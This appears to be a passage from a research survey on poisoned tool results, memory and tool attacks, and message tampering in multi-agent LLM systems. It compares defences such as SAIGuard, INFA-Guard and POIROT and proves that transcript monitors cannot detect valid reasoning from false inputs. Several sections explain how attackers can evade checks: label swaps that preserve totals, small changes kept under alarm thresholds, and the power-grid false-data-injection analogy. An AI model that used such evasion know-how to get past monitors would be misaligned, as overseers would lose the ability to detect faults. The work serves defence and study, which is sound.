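SAIGuard keeps a vector for each agent that covers its role, memory, tool access and past messages. When a new message arrives, the system adds it to the recipient's vector in a simulated copy of the graph. A graph neural network then estimates how the effects would spread, without running the language models. Each layer of the network represents one round of communication.

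A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the simulated state. It has trained only on normal runs, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, exceeds a threshold:

*threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD*

The median is the typical error on normal runs. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far those errors usually are from the median, and the factor 1.4826 puts MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages that come from outside the system. If someone tampered with a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender rewrite it.

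The system-wide error is meant to catch small changes that add up. In a pilot with six agents, Shi and colleagues attacked one agent through its tools. No single agent's state moved by more than 3% from normal, but the state of the whole system moved by 52%.

Averaged over four arrangements of agents, SAIGuard reduced the success rate of the PoisonRAG memory attack from 51% to 3%, and that of the tool attack from 54% to 10%. When an attacker rewrote messages between agents, the success rate fell from 14% to zero. SAIGuard is also better timed to catch false evidence, because it can stop a poisoned passage before an agent reasons from it.

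SAIGuard raises an alarm when a message looks unusual. "Store B: 300,000" looks as much like a normal revenue message as "Store B: 450,000" does, so the decoder should reconstruct it about as well. Even if SAIGuard flagged the query agent's message, it would ask the agent to write a new one. That works when an attacker has altered the message in transit, because the sender still has the original. Here, the query agent has only the swapped figures, so it would send them again.

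### Agents that others have misled

When a hostile agent persuades an honest one, G-Safeguard has labels only for the original attacker. INFA-Guard, the defence by Zhou and colleagues that treats "infected" agents as a separate group, gives each agent two probabilities: one that it is an attacker and one that an attacker has converted it. An agent counts as infected in round *k* if it meets three conditions:

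- It is not one of the original attackers.
- Its response was correct before the discussion began.
- Its response in round *k* shows that the attack has succeeded.

The separate label for infected agents matters because they keep spreading the falsehood after the attacker has gone. Zhou and colleagues compared a defence that dealt only with attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. Attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for the memory attack and 30% higher for the tool attack when the defence dealt only with attackers.

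INFA-Guard also treats attackers and infected agents differently. It replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker. It leaves an infected agent in place and uses a language model to edit the malicious content out of its reply, which is more sensible than cutting off an agent that isn't itself an attacker. With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of the memory attack from 38% to 6%, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 18%. For the tool attack, INFA-Guard reduced the rate from 68% to 2%, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 13%.

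The infected label does not fit the misinformed analyst, because the analyst fails the second condition. It had the swapped figures from the beginning, so it never held the right answer and no other agent converted it.

INFA-Guard also assumes that falsehoods come from other agents. Its training builds in the expectation that an infected agent has an attacker or another infected agent among its neighbours. If the system finds an apparently infected agent with no such neighbour, it either reclassifies that agent as benign or relabels a neighbour as an attacker or infected. This helps when someone has planted attackers in the conversation. But the database tool isn't a node in the graph, so INFA-Guard can't identify it as the source. If the analyst did look infected, INFA-Guard would either clear it or mislabel an honest agent, most likely the query agent.

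The replacement step would then cause another problem, because the replacement is a copy of another agent, with that agent's model, role, memory and tools. This is harmless when every agent is answering the same question, and it helps in the memory attack because the false passages are removed with the old memory. In the retail chain, however, the query agent's replacement would be a copy of the analyst or the reviewer and might have no access to the database.

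All four graph papers test G-Safeguard against a PoisonRAG memory attack on GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives attack success in percent after three rounds. The figures from Shi and colleagues are averages over four arrangements of agents, and the others are for random graphs.

| Paper | No defence | G-Safeguard | Newer defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 | 11 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | 27 | 4 | XG-Guard: 6 |
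| Zhou and colleagues | 38 | 18 | INFA-Guard: 6 |
| Shi and colleagues | 51 | 40 | SAIGuard: 3 |

G-Safeguard reduced the attack's success by about a quarter in two of these papers, by about half in another and by 86% in the fourth. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the spread. For example, Pan and colleagues count every agent that gives a wrong or malicious response, while Shi and colleagues look for the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. Even so, none of these numbers alone is a reliable estimate of how often G-Safeguard stops false evidence from spreading.

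### Asking the agents who caused a failure

Graph methods compare the agents' words without judging the content. A language model can read the same log and look for contradictions, such as a report that conflicts with a patient's records. In the simplest version, a single model judges the whole log. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether the agents that did the work can identify the agent at fault.

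The process begins with a list of every component that could have caused the failure, including agents, software, hardware and people. Each agent then reviews the session privately. It assesses its own behaviour, records what it noticed about the others, citing evidence from the log, and names any suspects. In the full version, the agents then read one another's assessments and ask each other questions. Finally, each agent votes in private for one or more components, or for none, and the system adds up the votes.

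Dellibarda Varela and colleagues could switch off the middle stages to find out which ones helped. They used three sets of failures. The first was 121 failures from the Who&When benchmark that arose naturally in small groups of agents. The researchers planted the faults in the other two sets, which came from RehabTeam, a simulated clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children, and TradingAgents, a simulated investment firm with twelve agents. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right components.

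In the best version, agents reviewed the session and voted without reading each other's assessments. The table compares this version's accuracy, in percent, with that of a single judge using the same model.

| Failures | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: judge / agents | GPT-OSS 120B: judge / agents | GPT-OSS 20B: judge / agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30.6 / 55.4 | 40.5 / 47.9 | 36.4 / 49.6 |
| RehabTeam | 17.3 / 63.3 | 32.0 / 46.7 | 12.7 / 30.7 |
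| TradingAgents | 53.9 / 85.3 | 33.3 / 83.3 | 40.2 / 66.7 |

The agents outperformed the judge in every comparison, by a statistically significant margin in eight, though they used 5 to 23 times as much text as the judge in the two simulations. In RehabTeam, the judge almost never identified the doctor who opens the case, and usually blamed a later agent or reported no fault. In TradingAgents with GPT-OSS 120B, it blamed the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that reads company accounts, in 68 of the 85 sessions where that analyst was not at fault.

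One of the planted faults, Sensor-X, is a false tool result. The walking robot reports that a child has trouble sensing the position of their limbs. The report doesn't fit the child's recorded level of walking ability, but the agents' later reasoning builds on it. With DeepSeek, voting straight from the log identified the robot as the source in one of ten trials, while voting after each agent had reviewed the session identified it in all ten.

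This is good evidence that a consistency check can catch a false result and identify the tool as its source. The evidence comes from only ten trials with one model, but an improvement from one to ten is large. The check succeeded because a second source in the session, the child's walking level, contradicted the robot. Sensor-X is therefore like the version of the store example in which the transcript also contains an annual report listing B as the larger store. The trials don't show what the agents would do if the robot's false report had matched everything else they knew.

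In TradingAgents, agents were much less accurate at identifying the compromised agent when they read each other's assessments before voting. With DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points, to about 36%, while the share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55%. The sessions happened to include a strange but harmless error, in which a data feed supplied company results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned the error in their assessments, and many then added the Fundamentals Analyst to their votes. They often still voted for the compromised agent too, but the analyst received at least as many votes. When the agents could also question one another, accuracy recovered by about 30 points but stayed well below that of independent votes.

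The possible culprits in TradingAgents included the external data feeds. The agents had noticed a real problem with a feed, but as a group they voted to blame the analyst that read it. An operator who acted on that vote would replace a working agent and keep the faulty feed.

The tests of POIROT also supplied information that operators of a running system lack. Every session contained a fault, and the method was given the number of components to name, so the results give no false alarm rate. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues designed the method for use after a session has ended and leave a live version to future work.

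In the store example, nobody would think to start the process, because the recommendation to close B looks like a success. If the operator ran it anyway, the query agent would report that it had passed on the database's figures accurately, the analyst that it had picked the lower figure, and the reviewer that the comparison was correct. All three reports would be true, and unless one of the agents had seen another source for the revenues, agents voting honestly would accuse no one.

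## Why valid reasoning from a false tool result passes

Checks on reasoning, actions, repeated runs and agreement between agents all miss the swapped store labels, except by accident, and for much the same reason. Each check compares things that agree because they all follow from the same false figures. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) makes this argument in general terms: checks that verify reasoning paths or flag contradictory outputs work when an agent behaves abnormally. But if someone has corrupted only the inputs that agents trust, every agent still does its job correctly, so "chain-level validators and reasoning monitors remain silent."

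*When Tools Lie* (2026), a paper about agents that use calculators and solvers for maths problems, also warns that a plausible false result can spread through otherwise coherent reasoning. The argument is convincing, but Long and Li's experiments don't test it.

### What Long and Li measured

Long and Li study driving systems whose agents share a library of functions for finding out what is around the car. They measure how far the car's planned path moves when an attacker tampers with this library.

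Long and Li attacked two systems. The first, AgentDriver, is based on *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) and has four agents. A perception agent, the only one that calls functions, reports on the car's surroundings. A memory agent adds context from past experience and rules, a reasoning agent combines the two, and a planning agent produces the path. The second system is based on *AgentThink* (2025), which introduced a single model that reads images and calls tools as it reasons. Long and Li split this model into a chain of agents that alternate between calling functions and interpreting the results.

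Both systems planned paths for situations in nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Long and Li report using 28,000 "scenes" for training and 6,000 for validation. They probably mean individual moments, because nuScenes has about 40,000 key frames (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*). Each moment comes with the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. Long and Li count an attack as successful if the planned path hits something or strays more than a set distance from the driver's path at any point.

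| | AgentDriver, no attack / attack | AgentThink, no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the human path | 1.46 m / 10.52 m | 1.57 m / 9.86 m |
| Paths that hit something | 0.25% / 4.58% | 0.31% / 3.57% |
| Success with a 3 m limit | 15.5% / 86.3% | 16.3% / 84.2% |
| Success with a 6 m limit | 2.5% / 82.3% | 2.37% / 79.5% |

The headline attack success rate is 86.3%, for AgentDriver with a 3 m limit. But 15.5% of plans met the same definition of success without an attack, so this limit also counts ordinary planning errors. The 6 m limit separates attacked plans from clean ones better. Under either limit, tampering with the function library did a great deal of damage.

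Long and Li then tried eight defences on AgentDriver, and the attack still succeeded between 78.7% and 86.3% of the time. These defences change what the agents read, for example by rewording prompts, marking where a tool's output begins and ends, warning agents about injected text, or adding safe entries to an agent's memory. None tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether one agent's output contradicts another's, so none is a consistency check.

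Long and Li argued that consistency checks would raise no alarm, but they didn't run one. They also didn't test their claim that these checks can detect BadChain, an earlier attack that plants faulty steps in an agent's reasoning. Experiments with ReAgent and similar systems show that consistency checks catch some agents that behave abnormally, but Long and Li's results don't show how often the checks miss compromised agents that behave normally.

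The paper also misidentifies the strongest defence. Its text names Boundary Awareness, which marks tool outputs and reduced attack success to 84.3%, but its table lists three defences that reduced attack success further, to 78.7%, 79.0% and 81.0%. All four are poor, so the mistake hardly affects the conclusion, but a reader who relied on the text would choose the fourth-best defence.

The age of the model matters more. The agents in AgentDriver were versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for this driving task. A current model might question a strange road report that GPT-3.5 simply used. Whether newer models notice false results is an empirical question that these experiments can't settle.

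### A check against the car's own speed

A ten-metre error is large for a three-second plan, because a car travelling at 36 km/h covers only 30 metres in that time. A very simple check might have caught such a plan without examining the agents' reasoning.

A car on the road has no human path to compare with its plan, but it knows its own speed and direction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a planner that keeps going straight at the current speed. Its path was 0.83 m from the human's on average, and 1.33 m away at the three-second mark. It did so well because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. Zhai and colleagues reduced the average error to 0.29 m with a small network that received the car's recent motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, but no camera images.

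These figures give a rough idea of how a speed check would have performed. Write *p* for the planned path, *h* for the human's path and *s* for the path straight ahead at the current speed. The distances between them must satisfy

*distance(p, s) ≥ distance(p, h) − distance(h, s)*

For AgentDriver under attack, the right-hand side is about 10.52 − 1.33, or 9.2 m. Without an attack, the plan should be at most about 1.46 + 1.33, or 2.8 m, from the straight-ahead path. An alarm threshold of 6 m would fall between the two averages.

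At least 77% of attacked plans must have strayed more than 6 m from the human path, even if every collision counted towards the 82.3% success rate at that limit. A few extreme plans therefore don't explain the average. When the false output went through the memory or reasoning agent before reaching the planner, 30–40% of attacks still counted as successes at limits above 20 m.

A speed check would therefore probably have flagged most of the attacked plans. It's hard to say how often it would have flagged clean ones, because the averages come from different experiments and don't show the sharp turns. Li, Yu and colleagues found that the straight-ahead path crossed the edge of the road in 8.62% of cases, averaged over the three time horizons. A human driver would have turned in many of those cases, which might have set off the check. The check also has to read the speed directly from the car's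 sensors, because an attacker might be able to falsify a speed that came through the same function library.

A collision check would have caught far fewer of these plans. The design by Mao and colleagues revises a path after a collision check, but only 4.58% of the attacked paths led to a collision. If such a check took the positions of other cars from a poisoned function, it would test the path against the wrong positions.

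This doesn't refute Long and Li's argument about reasoning monitors, because the speed check brings in a fact that conflicts with the false report. But their attack is a poor example of a hard-to-detect false result. A more careful attacker could keep each plan within the alarm's limit. Three metres is roughly the width of a traffic lane, so a plan could pass the speed check and still put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

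### Valid arguments and sound arguments

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

The misinformed analyst's argument is valid, because closing store B follows from the two revenue figures and the rule that the chain should close the store that earned less. But it isn't sound, because both figures are false.

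Someone can tell that the argument is valid without knowing anything about the stores, which could just as well be called X and Y. A solver can therefore check the steps automatically, using only the formulas. For the same reason, even a perfect validity test would accept this argument. To tell whether it is sound, someone has to find out what the stores actually earned, which they can't do by reading the analyst's reasoning.

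Some step checks confirm that each premise appears in the agent's source material, but this does not help either, because the tool put the swapped figures there.

An invalid argument can also reach the right answer. If the analyst recommended closing store A because A comes first in the alphabet, the chain would keep its better store, but a step check would correctly flag the reasoning. Avoiding bad closures and finding bad reasoning therefore require different tests, although the same alarm may sometimes serve both purposes.

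### Deriving the limit

Step checks fail here because an argument can be valid without being sound. A more general argument applies to any check of a transcript, even one that uses no logic.

Let *Z* be 1 if the tool is poisoned and 0 if it is honest. Let *t* be the full transcript, and let *r* be the tool results in it, each paired with the call that it answers. The argument has three premises:

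- Poisoning affects the rest of the transcript only through the tool results. Given the same task and the same results, the agent is just as likely to write any particular thing whether the results are true or false.
- The checker sees only the transcript. It has no other evidence about whether this tool is poisoned.
- An honest tool could have returned these results together.

It follows from the unchanged agent that, once the results are fixed, the transcript has the same probabilities in both cases:

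*P(t | r, Z = 1) = P(t | r, Z = 0) = P(t | r)*

It follows from the checker's limited view that the chance of an alarm depends only on *t*. To get the chance of an alarm for a given set of results, multiply each possible transcript's probability by the chance that the check would flag it, then add these products up:

*P(alarm | r, Z = 1) = Σ P(alarm | t) P(t | r) = P(alarm | r, Z = 0)*

The sum runs over every transcript that could contain those results. The first and last expressions are equal, so the alarm rate is the same whether the results are true or false.

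This holds however good the checker is, whether it is a solver, a panel of language models or a person with a week to review the transcript. The agent's reasoning may run to many pages, but all of it comes from the task, the tool results and the agent's own habits, which are the same whether the results are true or false. Once the checker has seen the tool results, the rest of the transcript gives it no further information about whether they are true.

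The same applies to doubts that the agent expresses. Suppose the analyst remarks that 450,000 seems high for store A. It would be just as likely to say this if A really had earned 450,000. The remark may usefully draw attention to an unusual result, but the evidence of poisoning is the result itself.

For the same reason, a check should flag misinformed agents by accident about as often as it flags clean agents that read the same figures. An operator might count these alarms as detections, but the poisoning did not cause them.

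So far the results have been fixed. Over many runs, a poisoned tool may return different results from an honest one, and a check can exploit that. Write *a(r)* for the chance of an alarm given the results *r*. Then

*detection rate = Σ P(r | Z = 1) a(r)*

*false alarm rate = Σ P(r | Z = 0) a(r)*

If the poisoned tool returns something that an honest tool never would, the check can flag it every time without raising false alarms. The requirement that an honest tool could have returned the results excludes this case. The check can still flag rare results, but it will then also flag the honest runs in which they occur.

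For example, suppose store A earns more than store B in one year out of twenty, and a poisoned tool always swaps the two figures. A check that raises an alarm whenever A is reported ahead will catch 95% of the swaps. That would be useful, but when the tool is not poisoned, the check would raise a false alarm in the 5% of years when A really does earn more.

If each store is equally likely to be ahead by any given amount, swapping the labels does not change how often each pair of figures appears. Every check then has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

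Most cases lie between these two. The largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate is

*½ Σ |P(r | Z = 1) − P(r | Z = 0)|*

which measures how different the two sets of results are overall. It is 0.9 for the stores where B usually leads and 0 for the evenly matched ones. An operator can't improve on this limit by reading the agent's reasoning more closely. The only ways around it are through the premises.

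### Tampering that reaches the agent

The premise that the agent is unchanged fails if someone has tampered with more than the tool results, as with a hostile analyst or a model with a backdoor. Such an agent may write something that an unaltered agent would not write after reading the same results. Its reasoning or actions can then contain evidence of the tampering, which is why ReAgent can detect some backdoors.

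A prompt injection is slightly different because it often arrives inside a tool result, and the model that reads it may be unchanged. The injection can be detected from the result, since an honest revenue query should not return an order to close store B. The premise that fails here is that an honest tool could have returned the result.

Long and Li's own attack contradicts the premise that the agent is unchanged, because the tampering affects which function the perception agent chooses before any function has returned a result. The agent called a function with an ordinary description 18.3% of the time and the poisoned one 98% of the time. This jump would be visible in the transcripts.

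One call wouldn't prove much, because clean runs include such calls too. A series of runs could reveal much more. If the runs were independent, the poisoned function would appear in ten out of ten about 82% of the time. An ordinary function with a call rate of 18.3% would do so less than once in 20 million sets of ten runs. Real driving situations aren't independent, since a car stuck behind a lorry may need the same function repeatedly, but an operator who counted the calls would still have good reason to investigate. If the attacker had added a new function, there would be no earlier call rate to compare it with, though calls to the other functions might fall.

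This comparison with past behaviour is a consistency check, and it could have flagged an attack that, according to Long and Li, such checks miss. Their argument applies better to the memory, reasoning and planning agents, which don't choose functions. These agents receive a false report and work from it as usual, so monitors that read only their reasoning would find little wrong.

### Evidence from outside the transcript

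The second way around the limit is to give the checker information that the agent didn't have. If the checker has the chain's annual report, it can compare each store's revenue in the report with the figure the tool returned. A person who has managed both stores could spot the error from memory. The log kept by Tao and Yin's proxy is another example of such information.

A language model that acts as the checker also has some outside evidence from its training. If a tool returned 50 degrees as the boiling point of water at sea level, the model could object without looking anything up. But it is unlikely to have learned what store B earned last year, and private facts like this are often the reason for giving an agent a tool. Other agents may also have useful evidence if they got it from a different source.

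A formal result in Huang and Deng (2026), *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, shows how much one outside fact can matter. In their setting, a solver correctly decides whether a property holds, and a language model reports the answer to the user. An attacker plants text that makes the model report the opposite. For example, if the solver finds that the property fails, the model might state that the solver found that it holds, and conclude that it holds.

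A monitor that compares only these two statements finds that they agree. An honest model would write the same statements about a property that did hold. Huang and Deng prove that the monitor therefore can't reject the false report without also rejecting the honest one. But a monitor that compares the model's conclusion with the solver's actual verdict catches every reversal and raises no false alarms.

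Huang and Deng consider a different attack, in which the solver is right and the attacker misleads the model that reads its answer. They exclude attacks on the solver, so any monitor that can read the solver's output always has access to the truth. In the store example, the tool's output is false, so a monitor has to get the truth from somewhere else.

Outside evidence can also make a check worse. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports experiments on monitors that look for errors in a model's reasoning. The rate at which monitors flagged sound reasoning rose by 58 percentage points when they were also given a false reference answer. In 82.9% of these false alarms, the monitor placed the supposed error in an intermediate step rather than the conclusion. More capable monitors made the same mistake.

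Suppose an analyst for the retail chain works from a correct annual report and recommends closing store A, while the monitor gets its reference answer from the database with the swapped labels. The monitor would probably flag the analyst and might even describe a specific mistake the analyst had not made. The operator would then suspect an agent that had done nothing wrong.

### Results that can't all be true

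The remaining premise is that an honest tool could have returned these results together. If each result is plausible by itself but the set is impossible, the checker can detect the problem from the transcript alone.

Suppose the query agent also asks for the chain's total revenue, and the tool correctly returns 750,000. An attacker wants the analyst to close store B. The table shows three ways to falsify the figures for the individual stores.

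| Tool results | Store A | Store B | Sum | Stated total | Store that looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 300,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 | A |
| Only A's figure changed | 500,000 | 450,000 | 950,000 | 750,000 | B |
| Labels swapped | 450,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 | B |
| 100,000 moved from B to A | 400,000 | 350,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 | B |

If the attacker changes only A's figure, the stores add up to 200,000 more than the total. Assuming the chain has only two stores and the figures cover the same year, the three numbers can't all be correct, and a checker that does the sum will always catch this. Swapping the labels passes the check, as does any other change that moves an amount *d* from B to A. B will look weaker as long as *d* is more than 75,000.

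The operator could also compare the average sale at each store. Suppose the tills recorded 10,000 sales at store A and 15,000 at store B. The average sale is 30 at both stores with the true revenues, but 45 at A and 20 at B with the swapped ones. That difference would be strange for two stores that sell the same goods at the same prices, but A's customers might buy more on each visit, so a checker that flagged it would sometimes be wrong.

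If the attacker also swaps the numbers of sales, the average returns to 30 at both stores. Each extra test therefore forces the attacker to change more results, which is harder if the results come from different places. Extra tests don't help if a single database fault has swapped all of A's and B's records, because every figure then moves together. The transcript might contain revenue, number of sales, staff numbers and rent that agree with each other but are listed under the wrong store.

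### The same limit in power grids

Power-grid engineers faced this problem before language-model agents existed. A control centre can't directly observe the whole state of a grid, so it estimates the state from meter readings and checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows how the grid is connected can change the estimate while the readings still pass this check.

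In the simplified model that they used, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* as follows:

*z = Hx + e*

The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and *e* stands for small measurement errors. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, *z − Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings expected from the estimate. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold *τ*, the system raises an alarm.

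Now suppose the attacker adds false data *a* to the readings. If *a = Hc* for some vector *c*, the new readings are exactly what the meters would have shown if the state had been *x + c*. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂ + c*, and the residual becomes

*z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*

This is the same residual as before, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones will too. The attacker can make the error *c* as large as they like.

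An example with three meters shows the connection to the stores. A substation supplies two districts. One meter measures the power going to district A, another the power going to district B, and a third the total. The state consists of the two districts' loads, so

*H = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1]*

where semicolons separate the rows. If the true loads are 30 and 45 megawatts, accurate meters will read (30, 45, 75).

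First suppose the attacker adds 20 to the first reading only. The readings become (50, 45, 75), and no pair of loads fits them. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is about 43.3 for A and 38.3 for B. Each reading differs from its expected value by about 6.7, so the residual has a length of about 11.5. This exceeds a threshold of, say, 3, so the control centre gets an alarm.

If the attacker chooses *c = (15, −15)*, then *Hc = (15, −15, 0)* and the readings become (45, 30, 75). The estimated loads, 45 and 30, account for all three readings, so the residual is zero. The attacker has swapped the two districts, just as the faulty tool swapped the two stores.

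The journal version of the work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), also shows how many meters are enough. If there are *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls any *k* meters can always find an undetectable change when

*k > m − n*

The difference *m − n* is the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to work out the state. In the example it is one, so control of any two meters is enough to falsify readings undetected. For instance, an attacker who controls the meter for A and the total meter can add the same amount to both. Without the total meter, *m − n* would be zero and one meter would be enough. Likewise, when the transcript contains no total for the stores, changing store A's revenue alone produces no contradiction.

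That number of meters is always enough, but on a large grid an attacker can often manage with far fewer, because most meters depend on only a small part of the state. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed only 10 to insert a chosen false value for one part of the state. The control centre also has to ignore small residuals because real meters are slightly inaccurate, and they showed that an attacker can use this tolerance to add a little more false data. A checker that allows for rounding in revenue figures lets an attacker add small errors in the same way.

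The attack is harder in practice than in theory. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to alter readings from meters that are often in protected buildings. Liu and colleagues also point out that experienced staff may notice something odd. Swapping store labels in a database is easier. It preserves the totals automatically, even when it happens by mistake, so nobody has to work out which changes will preserve them.

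Power engineers have since looked for ways to make the attacker's calculation fail. Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, describe devices that change the grid by altering the electrical properties of power lines, which changes *H*. False data that the attacker prepared for the old *H* no longer fits, so the residual is likely to grow. An operator of agents could similarly vary the questions that an agent asks, for example by requesting revenue by quarter in one run and by product in another. This might expose an attacker who had falsified only the expected answers. It wouldn't expose the swapped database, which would answer every question from the same false data about the stores.

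Another approach is to compare readings over time. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) tests whether each new reading is close to a weighted average of recent ones, after allowing for how the system normally changes. If the retail chain's records showed B well ahead of A for ten years, a sudden reversal would stand out even if the new figures were consistent with each other. This works only if the earlier figures came from a source the fault hasn't affected, because a database that swaps the labels may swap them for every year.

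Past records also help less when the false data changes gradually. Das and colleagues prove that their method rarely misses an attack above a certain strength, but the proof doesn't cover weaker attacks. An attacker who shifted 10,000 more each year from B's revenue to A's would produce no sudden reversal. If the stores' true revenues stayed the same, A would appear to overtake B in the eighth year, and by then the records would show B declining steadily.

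## Whether agents notice false results and what re-checking adds

A capable agent might not accept a false result. It may know enough to tell that the result can't be right, which breaks the premise that an honest tool could have returned it. Or it may call the tool again or read the underlying data, which adds new evidence to the transcript. Experiments published in 2026 show agents doing both, but the agents often give the false answer anyway, and re-checking helps only if it returns true information.

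### Agents with the true data within reach

Tao and Yin built the ToxicBench benchmark around their proxy. The proxy leaves the source tables intact, so an agent that reads the original rows can usually find the right answer. Each task runs twice with the same question, data and model, once with unaltered results and once with a poisoned one. Some poisoned results contain a wrong number, such as a total multiplied by some factor. Others attach a correct number to the wrong thing, for example by swapping two stores or the treatment and control groups of an experiment.

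A wrong final answer doesn't reveal whether the agent accepted the first result or checked it and went wrong later. Tao and Yin therefore use three measures, each a share of the runs in which the agent actually received a false result:

- Blind adoption: the agent gives the false answer without checking it or pointing out a problem.
- Adoption after checking: the agent makes a relevant new tool call after receiving the false result, but still gives the false answer.
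- Recovery: the agent checks or points out a problem, and gives the right answer.

A check has to produce new evidence, so an agent that only writes "verified" hasn't checked anything. The new evidence may also be false. If the misinformed analyst queries the database again, gets the same swapped labels and recommends closing store B, the outcome counts as adoption after checking. It counts as recovery if the analyst instead opens the original sales records and recommends closing A.

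The main evaluation used GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks. Tao and Yin ran it in three frameworks, which carry out the model's tool calls and return the results. All figures are percentages.

| Framework | Success, clean | Success, poisoned | Runs with a false result | Blind adoption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99 | 67 | 86 | 38 | 33 |
| smolagents | 98 | 59 | 74 | 53 | 15 |
| AutoGen | 92 | 66 | 86 | 27 | 32 |

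Poisoning lowered task success by 26 to 39 percentage points. These averages understate the harm because they include runs in which the agent never made a call that the proxy could falsify. If those runs succeeded as often as the clean ones, success in the remaining runs fell by about 37 points in LangGraph, 53 in smolagents and 30 in AutoGen. These drops are close to the blind adoption rates, so most of the damage probably came from agents that accepted the first result without checking it.

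Tao and Yin also compared three models on a smaller set of tasks, 34 with numerical errors and 24 with errors in labels, meanings or retrieved evidence. The table shows percentages averaged over the three frameworks.

| Model | Numerical: clean / poisoned | Numerical: blind adoption | Labels and meanings: clean / poisoned | Labels and meanings: blind adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99 / 49 | 62 | 100 / 65 | 35 |
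| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 / 78 | 20 | 94 / 85 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86 / 53 | 40 | 100 / 67 | 35 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, but it still lost 21 points on the numerical tasks. The framework also mattered, but neither LangGraph nor smolagents was consistently safer. With GPT-5.4-mini, LangGraph agents solved 32% of the poisoned numerical tasks, while smolagents agents solved 62%. On the tasks about labels and meanings, LangGraph agents did better, solving 79% compared with 46% for smolagents agents.

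Checking the size of a number can't reveal that its label has been swapped. In one task, the tool reported the treatment group's value, 0.145, as the control group's. One agent repeated the result and got the answer wrong, while another reread the rows and corrected the label.

Averaged over models and frameworks, agents blindly adopted the false answer in 55% of the runs with swapped labels and 62% of the runs with multiplied totals, even though they could have exposed the multiplied totals by adding up a few rows. In both cases they made a fresh check only 21% of the time, so whether a check could have caught the error made little difference.

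Agents seldom report a faulty tool, even when they recover from its false result. Two human annotators read 77 runs in which the agent had received a false result, including runs with a second attempt. The agent recovered in 60 of them but said in only one of the 77 final answers that something was wrong.

ToxicBench tests single agents, so these results don't show whether a reviewer agent would have caught the errors. Its main tables are also synthetic and have at most 12 rows. Rereading the source is much harder in a company database with millions of rows, so agents might recover less often there.

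### What a second attempt adds

Many agents accept a false result without checking it, so an obvious remedy is to tell them to check. Tao and Yin compared this instruction with having the agent try again, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. For each method with two attempts, they used the second answer.

| Method | What the second attempt receives | Success on poisoned tasks | Average time |
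|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain retry | The question | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification | The question, the first answer, and an instruction to check that answer against the source data | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with a checklist | The same, plus a list of things to check, which the first attempt also receives | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain retry did so well because the proxy falsified only the first suitable result in each run, and later calls returned correct results. An agent that started again therefore worked from correct data, whether or not anyone had told it to check.

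These figures don't establish that verification is worse than a plain retry. On 20 tasks that human annotators also scored, both methods solved every poisoned task. The automatic scorer had marked four of the verification method's correct answers as wrong. How much retrying helps is also uncertain. When Tao and Yin ran 16 selected tasks with a corrected version of the proxy, single attempts solved all 16, so a retry could not improve the result.

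Tao and Yin ran a more tightly controlled experiment to separate the effect of a second attempt from the effect of the evidence it receives. They wrote 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. In the first stage, a tool returned an average, sum or count that was about 25% too high or too low, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 24 questions incorrectly. In the second stage, the model either started again with only the question or reviewed its full transcript from the first stage. In both versions, it received a fresh result for the same query that was either true or false in the same way as before. They ran each question through every version twice, giving 48 answers per version.

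| Second stage | True result | False result |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review the transcript | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

The only failure with a true result came when an agent reviewing its work used up its requests on pages of raw data. In all other cases, the fresh result determined the outcome, whether the agent was reviewing its work or starting over.

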